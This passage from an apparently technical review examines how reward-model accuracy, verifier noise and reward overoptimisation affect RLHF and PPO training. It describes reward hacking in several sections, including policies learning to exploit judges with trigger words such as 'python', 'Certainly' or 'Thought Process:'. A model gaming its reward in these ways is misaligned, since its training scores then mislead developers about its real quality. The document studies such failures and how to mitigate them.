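The kind of noise explains much of why these scores are so high. The corruption applied to all 16 answers to a prompt at once. A false negative alone failed all the answers on every test, and a false positive alone passed them all on every test. In either case the rewards were equal, so the policy learned nothing from that group. Both errors together reversed the rewards. When each error had a 30% rate, 49% of groups kept their correct rewards, 42% had equal rewards and only 9% had reversed rewards.

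Swapping the two rates leaves these proportions unchanged, so the experiment can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. It does give an idea of how much single runs vary. The two settings that combine rates of 30% and 50% have the same expected signal, yet they scored 0.888 and 0.864. The drop from 0.892 with both rates at 5% to 0.869 with both at 30% is no larger than the gap between those two scores.

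At 50% each, $J$ is zero, but the score rose from 0.487 to 0.781. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt one part of the reward, a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, so the policy could improve a good deal just by learning to finish. The scores are also the best from each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The main experiment is more reliable because it repeated each setting three to six times. It reversed whole groups at a single rate. Late in training, the average score was within one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30%, the average was about two points lower than in the clean runs. Reversing separate answers did more damage than reversing whole groups, probably because it scrambles the ranking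 within a group. At a rate of 10%, the average peak was 0.864 with separate answers reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. However, the tolerance for noise varies between models. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

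With a KL penalty, random errors can lower the final result as well as delay it, so training for longer may not make up for them. One reason is that maximising $J$ times the reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence gives the same policy as maximising the full reward with a penalty weight of $\lambda/J$. At $J=0.4$, the penalty is in effect two and a half times as heavy, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

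### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the damage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces each mark with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one about −0.17. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they should. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and the corrected rewards become very noisy as the sum of the two rates approaches one.

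The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It gives an accepted answer a weight of $\rho^-$ and a rejected one a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. The average weight is 0 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so the gap in favour of correct answers is again $J$. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

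With exact gradients and purely random errors, neither correction changes the direction of training. The backward correction multiplies every difference in reward by $1/J$, and the forward correction subtracts a baseline of $1-\rho^-$ from the ordinary reward. Any benefit must come from other parts of the procedure, such as the KL penalty, the noise in each step, or GRPO's standardisation. The corrections bypass this standardisation because it would cancel them.

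The gains with real verifiers are modest. Gupta and Joshi report improvements of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. When Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The formula assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but here it consistently accepted the mistakes the model was most likely to make.

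### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A false positive is much more dangerous if the policy can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi call such errors exploitable, and describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that built them into arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean reward. When it accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because using it brought too little extra reward.

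The damage grew with the product of the trigger's initial frequency and the advantage it brought, much as the push on an answer does in a tabular policy. A trigger is more dangerous than a single overrated answer because thousands of answers can contain it, and training on any of them makes it more likely in the rest.

Verifiers have exploitable errors even when researchers don't add them deliberately. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with a language model as the judge, and 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

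By contrast, a systematic error that the policy can't trigger may be nearly harmless. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests accepted some incorrect programs and inflated the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on other problems. They conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows down or collapses, and that the error rate matters mainly when comparing errors of the same kind. Measuring a verifier's accuracy before training gives only the error rate, not the kind of error.

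### A low error before training is no guarantee

A reward model with an almost perfect test result can still lead to a terrible policy if it gives its highest score to a rare bad answer, as the model that ranked E first did. If that answer makes up one in a million test answers and its score is 2 too high, it adds only 0.000002 to the average error, but the policy that maximises the proxy reward gives it every time.

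A low average error guarantees that every individual error is small only if the average is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. If every answer has probability at least $q$ in the test data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no single error exceeds $\varepsilon/q$. For a language model, $q$ is too small for this bound to be useful.

A KL penalty can protect against rare errors if it is heavy enough. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

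$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the initial policy gives the bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and all others 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exponential multiplies the bad answer's odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With $\lambda=0.05$, the factor is about 485 million and the probability is above 99%. So halving the penalty can turn a rare error into the policy's usual answer.

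A short run may never get near these end points, because errors on isolated rare answers take a long time to have an effect. Errors tied to a common feature can matter much sooner, as the verifier experiments show.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Reward hacking in RLHF often looks less abrupt than these collapses. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with GPT-3 models and PPO, and found a formula for the gold reward that fitted their reinforcement learning runs well. It uses the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one:

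$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the gain per unit of distance early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$, and then falls. The formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope approaches infinity as $d$ approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. A single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The larger reward models therefore had little advantage per unit of distance at first, but that advantage grew as the policy moved further away. With $\alpha=1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

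More training data for the reward model also gave higher gold rewards and less hacking, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If so, testing a reward model before training the policy helps somewhat to predict how well it will withstand a long run, at least when the test answers come from the initial policy, as they did here.

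Why does the gold reward fall, and not just level off? Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, the gold reward is then above its average by a fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the proxy score's lead over its own average. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores never lowers the expected gold reward. Noise of this kind wastes effort but can't cause a decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from the policy moving towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better on average in that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the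 point where it helps.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline when they replaced the tests with a language model's judgement of whether a program would pass them. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and ended at 0.652, while the judge's marks kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked much later, at 0.871, and ended at 0.869. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs than the larger one did. They did only one run per judge, so the results illustrate the pattern but don't establish its cause.

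### Where the curves cross

Gao and colleagues' formula describes progress per unit of distance, but a training budget is counted in steps. They found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A reward model that moves the policy faster can therefore lead for a while even if it produces less progress per unit of distance.

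In this invented example, two reward models have $\alpha=1$. The fast, less accurate one has $\beta=0.4$ and moves the policy one unit of distance every 100 steps. The slow, more accurate one has $\beta=0.3$ and moves the policy 0.4 units in the same number of steps.

| Steps | Distance, fast model | Gold reward, fast model | Distance, slow model | Gold reward, slow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
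| 400 | 4.0 | 1.78 | 1.6 | 1.37 |
| 600 | 6.0 | 1.70 | 2.4 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 2.34 |
| 1,200 | 12.0 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 2.54 |

The curves cross after about 575 steps, so the less accurate reward model is the better teacher with a budget of 400 steps but a much worse one with a budget of 1,000. At a distance of 4, training with the more accurate model has produced a gold reward of 2.34, compared with 1.78 for the less accurate one, but it takes two and a half times as many steps to reach that distance.

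The early lead and lower plateau in the Pythia runs fit this explanation. But a less accurate reward model isn't always fast enough to lead. After one pass over the prompts, RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four public reward models, had usually produced the smallest gold gain. If it ever led, it had lost the lead by then.

KL divergence is a fair measure of efficiency only when comparing runs of the same training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy, such as a new phrasing habit, also increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward.

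### Steep rewards and flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Their method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its score. The approach seems to conflict with the finding that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives it a small gradient.

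Their reasoning starts from the assumption that similar answers have similar quality. If a reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most $a$ and the proxy scores by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $a$. If the policy produces pairs like this with probability $P$, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

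$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $K=2$, $a=0.1$ and $P=10\%$, the excess is at least 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The other half of the proof shows that flat maxima make such pairs rare, but it assumes that answers are points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Language models don't fit that assumption, so the case for the method depends mostly on experiments.

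One of these trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a KL penalty and resetting its reference point to the current policy at regular intervals. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward stabilised, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers. In this run, the policy learned fastest while the gradient was large, before the reward model became more accurate.

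This suggests the conflict is largely about timing. In the earlier case of one good answer among bad ones, the gradient grows until the good answer has a probability of one half, then shrinks. A penalty on the gradient therefore slows the policy down before that point and speeds it up afterwards. High reward variance matters most for leaving a poor initial policy, while flatness matters most for where the policy ends up.

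A small gradient alone isn't evidence that a reward model is accurate. Dividing every score by a thousand shrinks the gradient without correcting any errors, and a policy that always gives the same reward-hacking answer has zero gradient. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they didn't observe this.

The results are good so far. The table gives the percentage of the Qwen 2.5 policies' answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the training preferences.

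| Training | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The researchers also repeated the whole procedure with three different 1.5-billion-parameter starting policies and reward models. The gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. If this holds more widely, the choice of training method affects how much the reward model's accuracy matters.

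### Moving the crossing point

Stopping early is the simplest way to benefit from a fast but inaccurate reward model. In the invented example, a developer who stops training with the fast model at 400 steps keeps a gold reward of 1.78, and training with the slow model takes about 600 steps to exceed that reward. Occasional human judgements of the policy's answers would help the developer decide when to stop.

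A KL penalty had much the same effect in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle sooner. It would prevent the fast model's decline without raising its peak. In the Qwen experiments, however, the KL penalty gave clearly better policies than no penalty, even though the researchers stopped each run early. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the training settings, and the Qwen result seems to support that warning.

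Refreshing the reward model with new labels on the current policy's answers should move the crossing point much further. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold reward, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up. In the example, one refresh halfway through the fast model's run would move the crossing from about 575 steps to about 1,550. The benefit is proportional to $\beta$, so it is greatest for reward models that are easy to hack. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for very short stages, where the formula no longer holds.

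New labels are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every step without collecting more. They feed it the policy's internal activations and retrain a small part of it on the answers it currently scores highest and lowest. This raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over plain RLOO. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it already scores a hacked answer above a good one, the update will reinforce the mistake.

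Repairing a verifier's known weaknesses also helps for a time. Gupta and Joshi describe how retraining a judge on the triggers already found prevented all eight of the collapses seen before. A new search then found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where training would otherwise have plateaued, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one every tenth step was enough to reduce the problem to a delay. Preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier every second step.

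Another approach is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, by averaging their scores or by marking down answers on which they disagree. This works only as far as their errors differ. If each of $n$ reward models has the same error variance and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, then averaging is worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent reward models. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, are worth about two independent votes. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3. A trigger that fools all the members also produces no disagreement to penalise. The two methods for combining correlated judges that Gupta and Joshi review had not been tested in reinforcement learning, where a policy has many thousands of attempts to find an error that the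 judges share.

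## Do accuracy benchmarks predict how well the trained model does?

Few developers have the resources for a full training run with every reward model they might use, so most choose by benchmark score. Running RewardBench 2 on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, according to Malik and colleagues. Accuracy doesn't determine which reward model is the best teacher, but a benchmark could still be a good guide if higher-scoring reward models usually produced better policies. Several groups have tested this by training policies with many reward models and comparing the results with the benchmark scores.

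### Where accuracy predicts well

The best evidence that benchmarks predict performance comes from best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2. They then had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned but fairly weak language model, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and recorded how well each reward model's top choices did. The benchmark score and the average task score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, so a linear relationship with the benchmark accounts for about 76% of the variation in task scores. Scores on individual sections of the benchmark were also informative, and those on the mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks especially well.

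The researchers deliberately chose a weak model because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between and made the results less informative. Benchmark accuracy probably predicts results less well for a developer who samples from a strong model.

Benchmarks can also predict the results of reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each with one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO on each of 17 reward models and measured how well the resulting policies handled cultural questions in many languages. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results (a correlation above 0.77). Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual translation of the original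 RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%.

Both figures come from the same kind of training run, so the difference between them must be due to the benchmarks' content. CARB largely overlaps with the tasks used to evaluate the policies, whereas M-RewardBench covers general skills. GPT-4o also helped write CARB's questions and graded the policies' open-ended answers, which may have raised the correlation somewhat.

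An experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the prompts matter. They had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the prompts in an accuracy test but didn't change the prompts used to judge the trained policies. Accuracy predicted the results of PPO less well as GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a policy does after PPO, and found them much less predictive. They started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, used 17 reward models, and averaged the policy's scores on nine tasks. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) they found across various training settings. The initial policy scored 54.1.

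They call a reward model "on-policy" if it comes from the same model family as the policy and was trained on the same kind of prompts that PPO uses. The table below lists these reward models as "matched" instead, because this use of the term has little to do with on-policy accuracy, which depends on where the test answers come from. Three of the matched models were trained on data in which the researchers had deliberately flipped preference labels.

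| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The nine matched reward models with ordinary labels differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO differ by only 1.2 points. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scores 55.5 on the benchmark, the second lowest of the nine. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores are mismatched, and they raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, while each of the nine matched models raised it by at least 5.4.

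One comparison isolates the effect of the starting model. A reward model that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. Two others used the same data and training settings but started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored above 72 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 and 55.8. Both starting models descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model isn't enough to make a reward model matched to the policy.

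The training data made a smaller difference. Two reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on Skywork, a different preference dataset, raised the policy to 57.0 and 58.5. The Tulu data include answers from the policy itself, so reward models trained on them may score the policy's answers more accurately, as in the Pythia experiments. But a Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tulu data raised the policy no higher than 56.4. It isn't clear why the starting model matters so much.

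What is the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result here? It depends on which reward models one counts:

| Reward models included | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the lowest scorer | 0.21 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | −0.72 |
| Only the nine matched models with ordinary labels | −0.26 |

The lowest-scoring reward model gets 6.1 on a test where random guessing gets about 25, and PPO with it made the policy much worse. Most of the positive correlation comes from this one model, which no developer would consider using. The figure of −0.72 arises because the mismatched reward models score high on the benchmark but produce poor policies, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine, the PPO results are so close together that the slight negative correlation could easily be chance.

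Other benchmarks have the same problem. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues. For the 14 reward models with ordinary labels, all four scores correlate negatively with the PPO results, from −0.29 for PPE's human preferences to −0.81 for the original RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark, PPE, against trained policies in 2024. As *R-Align* points out, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of answer pairs. The policy doesn't keep producing new answers for the reward model to score, so it has less opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. A good result with DPO may therefore be weak evidence that PPE predicts how well policies trained with PPO will do.

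The nine may have scored about the same partly because there was little more to gain from the Tulu preference data. A DPO policy trained on the same data scores 60.3, about the same as the PPO policies, which suggests such a limit. Ivison and colleagues also found in 2024 that reward models of differing accuracy produced about equally good policies under PPO. Malik and colleagues kept only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their figures show the highest score a policy reached but not how quickly it got there, which could have varied widely among the nine.

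### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

The Llama-based reward model with the worst PPO result of the 14 ranks first of all 17 in best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote the 16 answers in the best-of-N test and was also the initial policy for PPO. So this reward model was good at picking out the initial policy's better answers, and its poor PPO result had another cause. That cause could be the gaps between its scores, or its judgement of the new answers that appeared as the policy changed. Neither affects best-of-N, and the experiment can't separate them.

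Wen and colleagues compared the two uses in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then optimised the same initial model against each reward model, once with best-of-N and once with PPO without a KL penalty. Any of the ten could play the gold reward model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 pairs of gold and proxy from only ten sets of training runs. They measured success as a fraction,

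$$\frac{\text{gold reward gained by training on the proxy}}{\text{gold reward gained by training on the gold model}},$$

and compared it with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row scores how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. The score is 1 if that proxy produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second best, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would score 0.31 on average, so accuracy helped even with PPO. Wen and colleagues still call the relationship weak, because proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

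They also found that a reward model's accuracy on a particular skill predicts results on that skill less well with PPO than with best-of-N. On mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.61 with best-of-N but only 0.15 with PPO. They suggest that training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy answers the others, which can't happen in best-of-N because the policy never changes.

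The most predictive test pairs also differ, with best-of-N results best predicted by pairs of a middling and a poor answer, while PPO results are best predicted by pairs of a very good and a middling one. This is presumably because PPO training moves the policy towards better answers, which the reward model still has to tell apart. Accuracy also became more predictive with more answers per prompt, even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

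This design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is in practice. All ten reward models have the same starting model and prompts, so none is mismatched with the policy. Their errors also come from random label flips, whereas reward models in ordinary use differ in systematic ways that a policy may learn to exploit.

### Counting only the errors that do harm

If accuracy predicts PPO poorly because many ranking errors don't matter, one could try leaving those errors out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* does this with harm-aware accuracy. Each test example has a better answer $y^+$ and one or more worse answers $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, and the reward model passes if

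$$\max_k r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_k^-)\;<\;\max\big\{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^+),\;V_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)\big\}.$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$ is the average score of answers sampled from the initial policy. Without this term, the condition would be the test for plain accuracy. Adding it also allows a wrong ranking to pass if every worse answer scores below that average.

In the five-answer example, reward model 2 misorders six of the ten pairs. In three of those six, the worse answer scores below the policy's average, so the model's score rises from 40% to 70%. The other three pairs involve answer E, which the policy almost never gives. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by how likely the policy is to produce its answers, which would raise this model's score above 99%.

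That seems a fairer mark for a fast teacher. But reward model 1, which is about 150 times slower to reach a gain of 0.3, still gets 100%. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so it can't detect a reward model whose scores are too close together.

It can also miss a serious mistake. Suppose a reward model scores an excellent answer below a poor one, and both below the policy's average. The example passes, although training will steer the policy away from the excellent answer. If the better answer were only mediocre, the same low score might do no harm or even help. The two cases look the same in the test data, which record only which answer is better.

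These weaknesses may help explain why harm-aware accuracy, though usually better than plain accuracy, was still a weak predictor of training results. Shang and colleagues suspect that a ranking contains too little information about the ground truth reward. If so, no adjustment to accuracy would fix the problem.

They also report regret, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by using a given measure to choose a reward model. This is more informative than a correlation for someone who has to choose a reward model. The earlier RLOO experiments by Razin and colleagues used four public reward models and six policies. In those experiments, a developer who always chose the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have lost an average of 5% of the best gain, compared with 12% for a random choice.

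The PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, which used 17 reward models, is a much harder test for accuracy benchmarks. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while the best teacher improved it by 6.6, so choosing by score gives a regret of 94%. Choosing the highest scorer among only the matched reward models reduces the regret to 14%, but a random choice among the nine with ordinary labels would do slightly better, at 10%.

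### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Generative reward models write out reasons for their judgments, so a benchmark can grade the reasons as well as the judgments. *R-Align* compares two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies are within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

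The two judges differ in their reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a person writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations, the reasons didn't match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

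They then calculated a fidelity score, the share of all examples in which a judge gives both the right verdict and matching reasons. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average results of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy.

The contrast between accuracy and fidelity depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Among the six other judges for which the paper lists policy results, accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with those results and fidelity has 0.90. The published figures are consistent with a set of seven judges in which the policy trained with RRM-32B averages about 54.8, well below the rest. Fidelity was therefore useful for detecting a very poor judge that accuracy did not reveal, but there is much less evidence that it ranks ordinary judges better than accuracy does.

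The paper's training experiment is more convincing because it changes one thing about the same judge. The policy scored 53.9 before RLHF.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained for correct verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained for correct verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

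Training the judge to give correct verdicts made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy trained with it hardly improved. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote most of the reference explanations and marked the benchmark answers, so the fidelity score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rely more on human reasons. They took explanations experts wrote for HelpSteer3, used GPT-5 to split them into separate points, and kept examples with three to seven points. Each judge lists five reasons and is scored on the average share of human points they match. Each reason can count toward only one point. Among 19 language models, the best matched only about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3 on reasons.

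In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models pick the right response. o3 counts the characters and finds that the other response leaves out the product's name. o3-mini credits the right response for its emoji and for a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, but doesn't check their length.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges on both verdicts and reasons. Using such a judge in RLHF improved the policy's creative writing results by 7%. Like the training experiment in *R-Align*, this suggests that judges teach better when their reasons are better. It doesn't establish that scoring the reasons of several existing judges predicts which one will train the best policy.

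### How the studies can disagree

The reported correlations between accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning range from below zero to above 0.77:

| Study | Reward models | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | Cultural tasks | Above 0.77 (CARB), below 0.32 (M-RewardBench) |
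| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Best checkpoint on nine tasks | 0.72, or −0.72 without flipped labels |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of the possible gain in gold reward | 0.64 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | Gain in gold reward | Below 0.4 |
| *R-Align* | 7 | Average of eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Much of this disagreement could arise even if accuracy had the same effect everywhere. A correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ in accuracy. Suppose it is $\rho$ across a broad set of reward models, and someone repeats the study with a set whose accuracies are only $u$ times as spread out. If the slope and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation becomes

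$$\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

If the correlation is $\rho=0.8$ across the full range of accuracy, it falls to 0.26 among reward models with a fifth of the spread. This could account for the low correlation in *R-Align*, where the judges were about equally accurate. Wen and colleagues deliberately made their ten reward models differ more in accuracy by flipping labels. But a narrow range can't explain the flat PPO results of the nine matched reward models, whose scores differ by 19 points.

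The studies also involve few reward models. With 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With seven, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.366 in *R-Align* runs from about −0.53 to 0.88, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. The interval around 0.947 is narrower but still extends down to about 0.68.

Studies also measure the policy's success in different ways. Gold-model studies use the same gold model to measure both the proxies' accuracy and the policies' success, which should make accuracy look more predictive. Tests of mathematics or coding measure skills that a reward model trained on general preferences may not reward. The length of training matters too, because the gain after a short run depends partly on how fast the policy improves, while the quality of the best checkpoint from a long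 run doesn't. The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, so results from one policy may not hold for another.

These correlations don't directly show whether making a given reward model more accurate would make it a better teacher, because reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, such as their starting model. Experiments that change a single reward model have had mixed results. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models with the same settings, one with ordinary labels and one with flipped labels. Flipping the labels lowered the benchmark score from 55.5 to 41.4 and the PPO result from 60.7 to 56.4. *R-Align* raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% by training it for correct verdicts, but the policy's average score fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. A large loss of accuracy can therefore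 do clear harm, but making an already accurate reward model more accurate may not help.

### Choosing a reward model

For best-of-N sampling, a developer can reasonably pick the reward model with the highest score, preferably on the section of the benchmark closest to the intended use. For PPO and similar methods, the benchmark seems more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for ranking decent ones. A gap of a few points between two high-scoring reward models is hardly a reason to prefer either.

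A reward model's lineage may matter more than its score. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training settings to a model from the same lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The preference data should also include the prompts the policy will train on. This takes more resources than a download but far fewer than a failed training run. However, the advice is based on one policy, and CARB predicted results well for that same policy with reward models that started from various base models, so a mismatch in lineage may not always be this damaging.

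A developer can also build a small accuracy test from the training prompts, since such tests were more predictive than RewardBench 2 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Wen and colleagues' results suggest including several answers per prompt, some of them very good, so that the test covers the distinctions a policy will need later in training. Sampling answers from the policy and scoring them takes little extra compute, and the same scores can be used to calculate both harm-aware accuracy and reward variance. If the reward model writes out its reasons, it makes sense to check a sample of them against human explanations.

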